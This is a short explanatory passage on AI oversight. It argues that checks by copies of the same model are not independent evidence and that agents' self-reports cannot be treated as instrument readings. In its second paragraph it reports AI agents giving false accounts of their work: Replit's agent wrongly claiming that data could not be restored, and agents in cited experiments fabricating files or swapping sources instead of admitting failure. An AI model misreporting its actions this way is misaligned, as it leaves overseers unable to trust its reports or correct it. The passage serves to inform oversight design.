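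Engineers protect power grids and aircraft partly by duplicating components, assuming that two will seldom fail together for the same reason. But forty copies of one model may all misread an instruction in the same way. A check by another copy is then closer to complete dependence in Swain and Guttmann's table than to an independent review. An overseer who sees 40 copies agree may have little more evidence than one copy would provide.

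Unlike a faulty gauge, an AI agent can give a fluent but false account of what it did, as Replit's agent did when it reported that Lemkin's data could not be restored. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that could not complete a task made up files or swapped in other sources instead of reporting the failure. Whatever causes such reports, an overseer cannot treat them as instrument readings. The decision to stop, pause or carry on has to rest on evidence the agent does not write, such as the database log.
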